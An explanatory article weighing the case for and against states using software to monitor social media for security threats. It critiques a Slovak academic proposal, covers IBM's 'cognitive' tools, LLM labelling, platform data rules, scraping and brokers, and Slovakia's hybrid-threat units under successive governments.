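# Machine-assisted monitoring of social media by states to identify security threats: the case for and against

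## What is machine-assisted monitoring of social media by states?

Social media monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of posts, accounts and connections on social networking services such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Telegram. States do it, among other reasons, to find people who may be planning an attack, extremist networks seeking recruits, and covert influence campaigns by foreign governments. The monitoring is machine-assisted when software goes through the posts and an official looks only at the small part it flags. In *Cognitive Analysis of Security Threats on Social Networking Services*, Fabián and Mintal (2020), of Matej Bel University in Slovakia, called this capacity necessary for any country's internal security, provided that the state preserves privacy and democratic conduct.

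Much of the practice falls under open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as newspapers, company registers and public posts. Social media intelligence (SOCMINT) comes only from social media, but it can include exchanges that the public cannot see. *Social media monitoring in the UK*, by Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, defines SOCMINT to include both private and public exchanges. The definition covers officials scrolling through pages by hand as well as "scraping", in which a program copies many web pages for later processing.

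### Who does the monitoring

Intelligence services look for plots, foreign spies and the hidden associates of people they already suspect. Police forces look for evidence of crimes and for signs of trouble around public events. Border and immigration agencies check applicants' identities and look for posts that count against them. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) lists social media intelligence among the tools governments use on migrants and refugees, along with GPS tags and facial recognition. Other units counter foreign interference, which is covert or deceptive activity by or for a foreign state to influence another country's public life. They look for accounts that act together while hiding who runs them. In Slovakia, the foreign ministry's Strategic Communication Unit handled part of this work. Fabián and Mintal described the unit as dramatically understaffed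 and lacking basic technical equipment.

Public bodies with no security role also monitor social media. When Privacy International asked 136 British local authorities whether they monitored it, over 60% said they did, for purposes including council tax, benefits and debt recovery.

### From a post to an alert

In an invented example, a student posts "bombing the central station saturday night, who's in" on a public account, with a photograph of an open rucksack. In graffiti slang, to bomb a place is to cover it in paint. The rucksack holds spray cans, but the photograph is dark and shows only two of them.

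A program called a collector copies the post. In the system that Fabián and Mintal proposed for Slovakia, the collector was a commercial product from the Czech firm Cogniware. It gathered public material through the interfaces that platforms open to outside software, and could add other data from online and offline sources. States also have other ways of getting posts, some of them less open. The agency receives a structured record with the text, the image, the time, the account name and any accounts that the student mentioned.

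Filtering comes next, because analysing every post in a country is expensive and most posts are irrelevant to security. Simple rules keep posts that are in a certain language, come from a certain area or contain certain words, such as "bombing" or "station".

Software then analyzes the remaining posts. A classifier, a program that assigns a post or a person to a category such as threatening or harmless, scores the student's post. A classifier that relies on word patterns will probably rate it as a threat. One that also analyzes the photograph may rate it as vandalism, or may miss the cans. Meanwhile, other software can check whether the student follows or replies to anyone the agency is already watching.

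If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. Someone chooses that threshold, and a lower one produces more false alarms for each real threat caught. Alerts can also respond to volume. Fabián and Mintal's design included a "deviation notification", which alerts the analyst when something in the stream of posts departs from its usual pattern. Several hundred remarks about a station in an hour might trigger it, but a single remark would not.

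An analyst then opens the post and reads what else the student has written. If the earlier posts show painted trains, and the analyst knows the slang, the analyst can settle the matter in a few minutes. The agency can then close the case, tell the railway police to expect graffiti, put the account on a watch list, or send officers to the student's home. The Slovak design ended more mildly, with reports containing policy recommendations that drew on the experience of university staff. Unless a rule requires deletion, the student's record stays in the database even after the case is closed, and later searches can find it.

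### Mapping, judging and following

People debating monitoring tend to conflate three tasks: mapping the actors in a discussion, judging the content of posts, and tracking a named person.

Actor mapping means working out which accounts matter in a discussion, how they group together and who is behind them. It uses the links between accounts, meaning who follows, mentions or replies to whom, and can be done without interpreting the posts. Judging content means assigning a label to a post, as with the student's rucksack. Following a named person means compiling a file on what that person posted, when, and who they were with. An official with enough time can do this using only a web browser.

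Evidence that a tool does one of these well is weak evidence that it does the others well. A map can identify the best-connected account in a discussion without showing whether its owner is dangerous. Fabián and Mintal make a general claim about the capacity to analyse the behaviour of individuals and groups, but their worked example is a map, with some word counts, of a Twitter discussion of the 2017 British general election. It does not test whether software can recognise a threat.

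Vendors' material also blurs the tasks. Defense One's *Refugee or Terrorist?* (2016) described a hypothetical use of i2 Enterprise Insight Analysis, an IBM product for investigators. An analyst already has doubts about one person, who has received several parking tickets outside a concert venue. The software finds a second person who was ticketed at the same spot at different times. Both follow the same DJ on Twitter, and the DJ is playing at the venue next month. The scenario treats these links as evidence of an accomplice, a date and a target, although neither person has posted a threat. It starts by mapping connections and ends by accusing two named people, who may simply like the same DJ and have parked illegally.

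### Targeted or bulk, public or closed

In targeted monitoring, a state watches named people or accounts because of a prior suspicion. In bulk monitoring, it scans the posts of many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. The student's post could have reached the analyst either way, through much the same software, but bulk monitoring would have scanned many more people's posts to find it. Some programmes are bulk by design. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, written during the Biden administration, describes US efforts at "situational awareness", which reach well beyond the investigation of particular crimes and tend to have few safeguards.

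One argument for bulk collection, from a National Academy of Sciences publication on signals intelligence quoted by Defense One, is that no software technique can fully replace having already collected the data when an agency identifies a new target and wants to know about that person's past. The person may have deleted everything before becoming a suspect. The argument is sound but has limited application to social media. The dispute at the time was over telephone records, which an outsider cannot look up afterwards, whereas many public posts stay online for years. For social media, it therefore applies mainly to posts that people delete or platforms take down. Defense One adds that defenders of the US telephone programme never tied it to public safety results in a way that convinced many members of Congress.

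As analysis gets cheaper, states are more likely to monitor in bulk. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, from November 2026, compares the likely change to a move from spearfishing to trawling, because agencies that once used data to investigate known threats may now use it to predict unknown ones. Computer Weekly's 2025 report of a panel chaired by Brian Leveson, the UK's investigatory powers commissioner, similarly said that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before, which is a reason for oversight.

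Anyone can read a public post, but a closed group admits only members, so an agency that wants its content has to join, find an informant or get the material from the platform. According to Just Security, police in Memphis created a fake Facebook profile to befriend Black Lives Matter activists and gather information. This was social media monitoring, but not open-source intelligence as the term is ordinarily understood. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions accepts, in its guide for fraud investigators, that a person may expect some privacy even in content that is open to all. Privacy International reports that the guide tells officers to take this into account.

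### What "cognitive analytics" meant

Fabián and Mintal called the analysis "cognitive" because IBM used that word. After its Watson system beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM gave the Watson name to a range of business products and promoted them as "cognitive computing". IBM's paper *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* defined this as "systems that learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". IBM preferred "cognitive" to "artificial" because Hollywood had given the latter bad associations.

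In *IBM unveils cognitive exploration to drive better business outcomes*, Rosati (2014) announced a "cognitive-infused" version of Watson Explorer, software for searching and analysing a company's documents. It applied language processing to unstructured text (customer comments, messages, social media, legal documents) and looked for trends and correlations. The customer featured in the announcement was a car-finance company with a call centre. A manual for a closely related product, IBM Redbooks' *IBM Watson Content Analytics*, lists the key concepts as facets, frequency, deviation, correlation, trend and sentiment. Most of these rely on counting how often a term appears, whether it appears more than usual, and which other terms appear with it. Sentiment analysis adds an estimate of whether the writer is pleased or angry.

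IBM offered the same software to security agencies. In *IBM Watson applied to intelligence problems*, Feuss reported that an IBM manager pitched Watson at a Washington symposium as a way to sort open-source material, from research reports to Twitter feeds, so that analysts would not have to page through keyword results to find anything useful. The company also built a demonstration for the 2015 refugee crisis, using i2 with some of IBM's cognitive features added. According to Defense One, the system compared a fictional list of passport holders with casualty lists, data on the black market for passports and invented border records, and could then score how likely each person was to be genuine. IBM's Andrew Borene compared the result to a credit score, one piece of information among several. Because the refugees were fictional, the demonstration could not show whether the scores were accurate.

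Academics used the label too. In *The Potential of Cognitive Social Mining Applications in Data Analytics*, Uma and SenthilKumar applied it to the mining of social media for national security. But the technology handled sarcasm and humour poorly, and these make up a good deal of social media. An article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, remarked that Watson could by then easily learn Japanese, "but not sarcasm or humour".

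Fabián and Mintal placed IBM's Watson Explorer at the centre of their system. IBM later withdrew the product from sale, on 14 April 2026.

### What language models changed

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, took over the analysis step, but the rest of the pipeline is largely unchanged. An analyst can now add a new category by describing it in a paragraph. Older tools required a word list or a large set of labelled examples, often a separate one for each language.

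Recent research on social media shows how this works in practice. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) used Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download and run. The model received each post's text and images, along with any post it quoted or answered. It labelled the language and sentiment from a fixed list of options and marked each topic yes or no. A keyword tool has no access to most of that context; Just Security gives the example of a tool that cannot tell a threat from talk about a video game. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation in several languages, used a model from the Qwen family that supports over 200 languages. Experts were too slow, and crowd workers would have needed both the language and an understanding of local politics.

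The cost of labelling posts fell at the same time. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than crowd workers or trained annotators, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the crowd workers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that models now cost from $0.00002 to $0.28 per judgement, or $20 to $280,000 per million. Those figures are for linguistic tasks such as finding the dictionary form of a word, and a long post with pictures would cost more. Still, with the cheapest models, an agency could drop the keyword filter and label everything it collects.

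These are researchers' uses, and sorting posts by topic is easier than spotting an attacker. According to *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), researchers who label text and images together increasingly take shortcuts to save money, and hardly anyone has checked how these affect the conclusions.

### What outsiders know about intelligence agencies

It is hard to establish how far intelligence agencies have adopted such models. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, attempts to do so with a focus on the United Kingdom. It had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements because British intelligence agencies fall outside the freedom of information law.

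The heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI, with help from private companies, for tasks from summarising text to finding key information in large amounts of data. In 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund a further £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's cloud division had a contract to host data for the agencies.

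The remaining findings are inferences. Privacy International concludes that the agencies' AI "can likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movement and identify targets. In its full report of the same name, it says it based this on limited public information and on assumptions from what other countries do and what the tools are capable of. The inference is reasonable, since commercially available software does most of these things. However, Privacy International campaigns for tighter rules, and its findings do not answer the most useful questions: which models the agencies run, on whose posts, and how often the output is wrong.

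Official denials do not settle such questions either, even when they come from bodies that must answer information requests. In August 2022 the Department for Education told Privacy International that it did not monitor social media. In October 2023 The Observer revealed that the department had been keeping files, some of them 60 pages long, on the social media activity of at least nine education experts.

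## Why would a state need it?

Few people would dispute that reading social media can help a security service. Fabián and Mintal made a stronger claim, calling the capacity to do it quickly "a necessary condition" of internal security. If they are right, a country without that capacity cannot ensure its security, however good its police, courts and border guards are.

### The argument, step by step

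Fabián and Mintal start by arguing that cheap technology lets unknown people compete for public attention with politicians, governments and international organisations. Reaching a whole country used to require a newspaper, a broadcaster or a political party, but now a phone and an account are enough. In the Twitter discussion the two researchers mapped, a mother of two from Manchester with no proven political links scored higher on their measure of influence than Theresa May, then prime minister.

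Some of the newcomers are hostile. Fabián and Mintal were mainly concerned with people who spread disinformation to undermine confidence in the state and in democracy, but governments also face more violent opponents. In August 2026 somebody used a drone carrying explosives to attack a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. According to Teraz.sk's *Minister vnútra očakáva ďalšie pokusy o útoky v rámci hybridnej vojny* (2026), the German government assumes that somebody hired "disposable agents", people recruited for a single job, and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, expects more attempts. Two months before the attack, Dobrindt had opened a joint centre in Berlin to counter hybrid threats, as Європейська правда's *У Німеччині відкрили центр захисту від гібридних загроз* (2026) reported. Hybrid threats are sabotage, cyberattacks, disinformation and other hostile acts short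 of open war.

Hostile actors leave traces in their replies, mentions and follows. Fabián and Mintal argue that a state which uses these traces to map hostile actors will understand them better and design better countermeasures. Speed matters because a false rumour about polling stations, for example, must be corrected before the polls close. They conclude that the state must be able to quickly analyse what people do on social networks and then limit the harm, while preserving privacy and democratic conduct.

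*#Intelligence*, published by the London think tank Demos (2012), had made a fuller case eight years earlier. It was written by David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, with Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller. Miller set out the central argument in Prospect's *surveillance needs a status update*, writing that as people move their conversations to social media, a government that does not adapt risks abdicating its most fundamental task, protecting its citizens.

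Omand, Bartlett and Miller attached six conditions. The state must have a sufficient and lasting reason to collect information, and an honest motive. Its methods must be necessary and proportionate, and a proper authority must approve them, subject to outside oversight. It must have a reasonable prospect of success, and must turn to secret methods only after open sources. When the paper came out, Bartlett added that security work depends on the public accepting and understanding it. Fabián and Mintal include most of this in their shorter proviso.

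Omand (2015), in *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*, also argued that privacy and security need not be a trade-off, because an insecure state is badly placed to protect any right, including privacy. This is surely true of a state in serious disorder. The argument is less helpful to a fairly safe country deciding whether to buy one more monitoring program, which may add little security but would significantly reduce privacy.

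### Volume and warnings

The amount of material is another reason to use machines. Fabián and Mintal collected tweets for one hashtag, on a single topic in a single country, and the tag appeared in them 14,131 times. If each of those was a separate post, an analyst reading one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about five days to read them all.

Bulk monitoring requires software because there are too many posts for people to read, but that doesn't show that a state needs bulk monitoring. An agency that watches forty suspects has far less to read. Defenders can make a good case for bulk monitoring against covert influence campaigns, which often have no obvious suspect at the start and become visible only when someone compares thousands of accounts and notices that they post the same things at the same times. The case is weaker for violence, because a relative, a teacher or an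 informant can supply a name.

Attackers also often announce what they are about to do, which specialists in threat assessment call leakage. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 announced the attack on the message board 8chan minutes before it began. A state that does not monitor such posts may miss a warning, and its ministers would have to explain afterwards why nobody had looked. Still, a few minutes' notice helps only if someone can establish almost at once who is posting and from where. And even if most attackers post threats, most people who post threats may never attack anyone.

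### From useful to necessary

All of this supports the view that monitoring can help. To show that it is necessary, Fabián and Mintal would have to show that states cannot keep their citizens safe without it, and that nobody else could do the monitoring for them. They do not argue for either point. They assert the necessity in their introduction and repeat it in their conclusion, but the rest of the paper mostly maps a British election debate.

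They say Slovakia lacked this capacity in 2020. If the capacity is strictly necessary, Slovakia could not ensure its internal security then, yet they name no attack or other specific harm there that better monitoring would have prevented.

The best defence of the claim depends on the word "ensuring". A town without a fire brigade may go for years without a serious fire, but that is luck, and the town has not ensured its safety. Read this way, the claim is about risk, which makes it much more plausible but also means it needs figures to support it. Towns pay for fire brigades because they know roughly how often buildings burn and how much a fire engine helps. A government considering monitoring would want to know how often it catches threats that other methods miss, and whether the same money would do more good spent on detectives. The 2020 paper has no such figures.

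Fabián and Mintal call the monitoring capacity necessary together with protections for privacy and democratic conduct. They therefore give no reason to run a programme that violates privacy, even if it works. They do not discuss what a state should do if it cannot have both the capacity and the protections.

Their proposed system also has no part that would provide that protection. They wanted to host it at a crisis management centre in their own university faculty. Besides the Cogniware collector and Watson Explorer, it would use Gephi, which draws networks, and IBM's SPSS Modeler, which builds predictive models and might, for instance, detect automated accounts. The outline does not cover who may search the records, when the system deletes them or who checks on the analysts. It is only a paragraph long, so the omission may mean little, and the two researchers did withhold private users'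 account names from their published tables. They did discuss software licences and the platforms' limits on data as obstacles, which they thought favoured larger countries. IBM part-funded the work, though the researchers declared that the funders had no role in it.

### Could someone else do it?

Defenders of state monitoring can fairly object to a country's security depending on the choices of platform companies and their owners. Platforms are the obvious alternative to the state, since they hold login records that outsiders cannot see and can remove an account at once. But each company decides how much to spend on monitoring and in which languages, and Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, is a small market. Owners can also have political sympathies. In an interview published as *Democracies Do Not Disappear Voluntarily*, Kaňuchová (2026) noted that Elon Musk, who owns X, had shared a speech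 in which Milan Mazurek, a far-right Slovak member of the European Parliament, claimed "oppression of the white race".

But a state with its own tool also depends on the decisions of private companies. Fabián and Mintal's system relied on a Czech company's data-collection tool, an American company's analysis software and whatever access the platforms chose to give. Any of these companies could cripple the system by ending a product or cutting off data.

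Charities and volunteers were already doing much of the work in Slovakia. Fabián and Mintal mention several organisations, including GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, although they call the country's approach vague. EU DisinfoLab (2023), which studies disinformation campaigns, found that the Slovak state largely ignored the problem until 2020 and that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) mostly filled its role. Victor Breiner, the former defence ministry adviser whom Kaňuchová interviewed, said that the work of countering Russian influence had fallen to a small group of activists for almost 15 years. So groups outside the state can do at least part of the job. Breiner also regards Slovakia as a showcase of successful Russian influence, which suggests that these groups' efforts were not enough, though it doesn't show that state monitoring would have succeeded.

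Funding is a weakness of this arrangement. Breiner said that the grant system had largely collapsed, leaving a few organisations struggling, though most had switched to donations from the public. A defender of state capacity would say that security monitoring, like an army, should not depend on voluntary contributions.

People who worry about state power also raise a democratic objection to NGOs doing this work. *When civil society collects intelligence information*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, describes work by Karen Lund Petersen and Vibeke Schou Tjalve on what happens when those who provide security and the public meant to control them "fuse into one". An NGO that sends the police lists of suspicious accounts is badly placed to criticise what the police do with them. The Slovak government's office for civil society commissioned Kaliňák, Adámek and colleagues' *Analýza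 príležitostí a rizík zapájania mimovládnych neziskových organizácií*, a study of the opportunities and risks of involving NGOs in countering hybrid threats.

A state could pay companies to monitor social media for it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned that private sellers of open-source intelligence were out-competing the UK's intelligence agencies, and urged the agencies to make far more use of open sources themselves. It was worried because these firms can sell to any customer, which could include a hostile government. But the same facts could also be a reason to rely on companies, since a state that can buy good analysis has less need to produce its own.

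Whether these substitutes are adequate depends on the task. Researchers can map a public discussion and publish the map for others to correct, but they cannot get a court order for a subscriber's name or stop a man on his way to a railway station. Some part of the state must be able to receive a warning and act on it, but that is a much smaller capacity than Fabián and Mintal describe.

### Does popularity show danger?

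Fabián and Mintal's map shows that an unknown person can become prominent in an online argument, but the security threat they describe is hypothetical. They wrote that if the Manchester account had belonged to a hostile actor, it might have been a potential security threat, for example through foreign interference in the election. Nothing suggested that it did. They also warn that their influence score ignores context and that social media users do not represent the population.

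A defender can reply that prominence helps an agency judge where an attack would do most damage, much as a safety inspector starts with the largest dams. The analyst checks the account, finds a mother of two and moves on. This is reasonable up to a point, but unlike a dam inspection, the check intrudes on someone's privacy. Officials would be looking into a private citizen because other people paid attention to what she posted about an election.

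Slovakia raises a harder problem because its most influential hostile voices were already prominent, unlike the obscure accounts that Fabián and Mintal imagined undermining established institutions. In *Assessment of Slovak Strategic Communication Structures and Capabilities*, Šefčíková and Tkáčová (2023), of the Prague Security Studies Institute, found that hostile narratives about the EU, NATO and Ukraine had become part of mainstream politics. Their main example was Robert Fico, who lost power in 2018 and returned as prime minister in October 2023. An accurate survey of hostile influence in Slovakia in 2022 would probably have put him, then an opposition leader, near the top, so officials doing their job would also have been monitoring the government's chief rival.

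### What Slovak governments did with their units

Fabián and Mintal had asked for stronger action, and Slovakia took some after the 2020 election. The National Security Bureau set up a department for hybrid threats and disinformation. Grajcarová's *Department for hybrid threats and disinformation set up* describes it as the second state body, after the foreign ministry, to systematically monitor information operations. In June 2021 officials discussed investing in staff and software to counter disinformation, a plan described in the Slovak Ministry of Defence's *Action Plan for Coordination of Fight Against Hybrid Threats*. Daniel Milo left GLOBSEC to direct the interior ministry's new Centre for Countering Hybrid Threats.

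Šefčíková and Tkáčová describe how strategic communication, the state's planned effort to explain itself and rebut falsehoods, grew from one small department at the foreign ministry to units in several ministries. The European Social Fund paid for much of this expansion. Much of the units' work was communication rather than monitoring. They trained civil servants, ran campaigns with celebrities, and debunked hoaxes on a police Facebook page with 151,000 followers. The interior ministry's centre also analysed the country's vulnerabilities on subjects such as migration and elections.

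Breiner was scathing about all this, telling Kaňuchová that the units existed "mostly on paper" and received no money from the state budget. He had written one of the strategies himself and said the government had an unspoken rule of approving only those that cost nothing. His claim about the state budget is compatible with the European money. Šefčíková and Tkáčová were kinder about the effort but also judged its impact limited.

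The opposition saw the units as a weapon against it. In May 2023, four months before the election, Fico said that state experts had called the opposition a hybrid threat. The ministry replied that its work was apolitical and that it would not let anyone drag officials into an election campaign, according to *Interior Ministry*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. The ministry declined to comment on Fico's specific claims.

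Fico won, and the people who had built the units left. Ukrinform's *Disinformation experts leaving Fico’s government in Slovakia* lists the departures. Milo resigned, saying he could not continue under the new government. David Puchovský, who ran the police's page on hoaxes, left over what he called unprofessional interference by the ministry. The government office let the contracts of six strategic communication officials lapse. Its new head, Juraj Gedra, described the experts as "dozens of political activists" whose task had been to give Slovaks one obligatory opinion on subjects such as Ukraine and NATO. The new interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, whom the police page had once accused of spreading conspiracies, promised not to interfere with it, but added that it "just won’t deal with issues it maybe should not".

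Political Capital's *Fico's government reopening ties with Russia leaves Slovakia vulnerable to hybrid threats* reports that the ministry still called hybrid threats a serious risk and said it would strengthen the state's resilience. But in *Ako sa chrániť proti hybridným hrozbám*, a June article in the weekly *.týždeň*, Haburaj and Zahorjan (2026) found an alarming misunderstanding of hybrid threats in the government's security report for 2025 and blamed it on cuts to the state's capabilities.

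The Slovak government used intelligence against its critics. *Slovakia in Crisis* (Kyjovský, 2025) reports that Fico faced a vote of no confidence in January 2025. He had parliament close the session to the public and presented a classified report by the Slovak intelligence service, SIS, whose director is the son of an MP from Fico's party. Fico accused the opposition of planning a coup. One of the report's key claims concerned an email that a local initiative against extremism had sent to about 130 other NGOs. The person who wrote the email said it contained an AI-generated list of suggestions, and the initiative later posted the full text on Facebook.

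Fico also showed a photograph, taken at a public debate in 2023, of a protest organiser with the commander of the Georgian Legion, a unit that fights for Ukraine. As in IBM's scenario of the parking tickets outside the concert venue, the reasoning is that two people who were in the same place must be plotting together. ThePrint reported that the State Security Council, which Fico chairs, told the government to plan preventive measures, and that the protest groups and the opposition firmly rejected the accusations. According to *Slovak PM Fico* (Mihočková, 2025), the council took up these fictions while Russian-backed groups were openly urging Slovaks to form "partisan cells".

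### Relying on good faith

None of this shows monitoring software going wrong, because the known material was an email, a photograph and, by one account, wiretaps. A personal blog, benborges.xyz (2025), reports that a former SIS officer named Kulik thought the service may have broken the law by admitting to the wiretaps. There is also no evidence that Fico's government used the old hybrid-threat units against its opponents. It mostly let them decline, which is a separate problem for anyone who thinks a country needs them to be secure.

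The Slovak case shows how little the founders' intentions count once other people take over. Milo's centre and Gedra's office could both say they were defending the state from manipulation, and each side thought the other was doing the manipulating. *How Slovakia's Government Mainstreamed Extremism and Undermined Democracy* (Mihočková, 2025) reports that people known for spreading disinformation held official posts by June 2025. Analysts who stayed on could have ended up working for the people they used to study.

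Defenders can answer that a bad government can misuse any security power, including the police, and nobody proposes to abolish the police. Omand (2014) accepted that authoritarian governments can use the same digital capabilities "to uncover dissent and exercise dictatorial control", and relied on effective controls to prevent this in a democracy. But a government may also be able to weaken those controls. Liberties (2026), a European civil liberties network, found a systematic effort in Slovakia to weaken independent oversight and centralise executive control. JURIST's *UN concerned over deteriorating fundamental freedoms and civic space in Slovakia* reports that United Nations human rights experts urged the government to stop surveillance of political opponents. The condition of honest motive in *#Intelligence* gives little protection under such a government if ministers judge their own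 motives.

Monitoring also differs from ordinary policing in the records it leaves behind. A new minister can dismiss the analysts in a week but keep their records, and could use a list of accounts hostile to the last government to identify the new one's friends and enemies. Fabián and Mintal's plan to house the system in a university might have given it some protection, since ministers do not hire and fire university staff. European funding gives less protection. Mihočková wants the EU to invest in well-resourced communication centres in every member state, but the earlier Slovak units ran on European money and the new government still decided who worked in them.

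Some Slovak institutions have resisted the government. When it abolished the whistleblower protection office in late 2025, the Constitutional Court suspended the decision. Elections are another check. *Faster* (2026), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that in autumn 2025, 65% of Slovak voters wanted the government to resign. The next general election is due in 2027, so anyone designing a monitoring unit in Bratislava before then has to assume that their opponents may later run it.

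## How do states obtain the posts and find out who wrote them?

Private companies hold nearly all social media posts. A state can request posts through a platform's official interface, copy them from web pages, buy them from a vendor, befriend the author under a false name to see them, or demand records from the platform. Identifying who wrote the posts is usually harder than getting them.

### Official interfaces and the Geofeedia affair

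An application programming interface (API) is a platform's official channel for outside software. Fabián and Mintal used Twitter's API for their election map and in one day collected data on 12,434 users and 19,888 connections between them. The platform decides what data the API provides, what it costs and who may use it.

Police forces used to get data from these interfaces through private firms. Geofeedia, a company in Chicago, sold software that placed posts from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram on a map, so an officer could pick a street and read what people there were posting. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that the company had promoted its product to police as a way to monitor protests, and the platforms cut off its access to their data. The Daily Dot reported that Facebook and Instagram also cut off a competitor, SnapTrends. SnapTrends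 had no contract with Facebook and had used the API open to developers generally. Facebook objected less to the surveillance than to firms repackaging and selling its users' data.

Twitter took a stronger line. Chris Moody, one of its vice presidents, said that using its data "to track or profile protesters and activists is absolutely unacceptable and prohibited", Silicon UK reported. Facebook and Instagram then reworded their rules to ban surveillance explicitly. According to TechRadar's *Facebook updates policy to prevent your data from being used for surveillance*, Facebook said it had already spent several months acting against developers who made surveillance tools.

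### The platforms' rules in 2026

The bans were still in force in April 2026. X's *Restricted use cases* forbids anyone to use X data for surveillance, including tracking protests, investigating unions or activist groups, and profiling individuals. Developers may not infer a user's political beliefs or whether the user has committed a crime. They may link an account to a named person only with the user's consent or in ways the user would reasonably expect.

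Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans the use of data it supplies for surveillance, which it defines to include processing data about people or events "for law enforcement or national security purposes". It also bans attempts to re-identify people in that data. Taken literally, these terms rule out the system that Fabián and Mintal proposed for Slovakia, which depended on the platforms' APIs.

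Enforcement is harder to judge. X can suspend a developer's access, and Meta can review and monitor an app and audit it, normally no more than once a year. These powers work best against developers who register and describe honestly what they are doing. A vendor can also argue that its product is not surveillance. Dataminr, which sells alerts about posts, told The Intercept that its software did not let government customers "target, monitor or profile social media users". But if an agency asks for alerts on a hashtag, the people who use that hashtag most will appear in its alerts repeatedly.

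### Scraping, monitoring firms and data brokers

A scraper collects what a page displays without using the API. If it logs in with an account that other users have accepted as a friend, it can also collect what those users show only to friends. Platforms try to detect and block scrapers, and X's *Developer Agreement* bans scraping. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, whose software the Los Angeles police had tried out in 2019. Meta alleged that Voyager had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to scrape the profiles of over 600,000 Facebook users.

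An agency can also hire a monitoring firm to collect posts. The FBI used Dataminr to search posts for chosen terms and send alerts, then moved the work to another firm, ZeroFox, on 1 January 2021 under a contract worth $14 million. According to The Intercept, an official in the FBI's Washington office called Dataminr's tool "crucial" and warned that without it staff would go back to scrolling through social media by hand. A report by Senate Democrats found that the change, made days before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, had hampered the FBI's efforts to detect threats.

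The customer also relies on the firm's judgement of what counts as a threat. Dataminr forwarded jokes about Donald Trump's weight to the US Marshals Service. In 2015 ZeroFox labelled two Black Lives Matter organisers, DeRay McKesson and Johnetta Elzie, a "high severity" physical threat, with no evidence that anyone suspected them of a crime. ZeroFox says it has since improved its labelling and that people now check every alert.

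Data brokers collect personal records from apps, shops and public registers and sell them. These records include addresses, phone numbers and location histories, so they are more useful for identifying an author than for finding posts. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments that the law required. Common Dreams (2026) lists broker platforms among the tools the department's immigration agents use, and says they let agents get around the need for a warrant. Brokers' records can be out of date or attached to the wrong person, and someone who shares a phone or moves often is easy to confuse with somebody else.

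### Do closed interfaces favour large countries?

Fabián and Mintal complained that the platforms' limits on data might favour larger countries, which can scrape illegally, sign exclusive contracts or buy expensive datasets. They accepted that the platforms had reason to fear misuse.

X's and Meta's current bans on surveillance apply to large and small states alike. X now sells API access through prepaid credits, so a small customer can buy a small amount of data, but paying does not lift the ban. In practice, the complaint is partly right, because a state that obeys the rules gets little, and one that goes around them needs money or technical staff. But a small country can sometimes afford the price. The police department of Minneapolis, a city with less than a tenth of Slovakia's population, was a Dataminr customer.

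Since 2020, the EU has created a new route to the data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public security. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers who want data that is already public must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only for this research. For non-public data, they must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles many of the largest platforms, repeats the affiliation requirement for applications made to it in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

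These conditions effectively exclude security agencies from the non-public data, although they do not mention them. An intelligence service is not a research organisation and could hardly promise to publish what it finds. Looking up suspects in public data also does not count as research on systemic risks. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) distinguishes researchers' access from that of authorities, which can request data under Article 40(1). That right belongs to the regulators who enforce the DSA, and they may use it only to check that platforms comply.

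A university laboratory like Fabián and Mintal's is in a much better position. It could apply to study covert influence on a Slovak election, and the government could read the published results. It would have to disclose any funding from IBM and show that it was independent of commercial interests. The terms of access might not let it give the raw data to officials. CrowdTangle, a research tool that Facebook has since closed, let researchers share results, but not raw data, with governments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Comparing Platform Research API Requirements*.

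The DSA route is also slow. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on a request for non-public data, and an election campaign may be over by then. Platforms are supposed to provide public data without undue delay, but they have resisted. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against X in 2024, and against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, for giving researchers inadequate access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for this. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) found that platforms were restricting outside scrutiny even as they relied more on AI. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still found significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

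A small EU country can now learn something about influence campaigns through its universities, if the platforms cooperate. A state that wants to watch particular people still has to buy, scrape or demand the data. The United States has a large advantage in this because most of the big platforms are American companies.

### Undercover accounts

Investigators who join a closed group under a false name can see posts, photographs and lists of friends that outsiders cannot. This method is slow and works only if somebody accepts the request to join.

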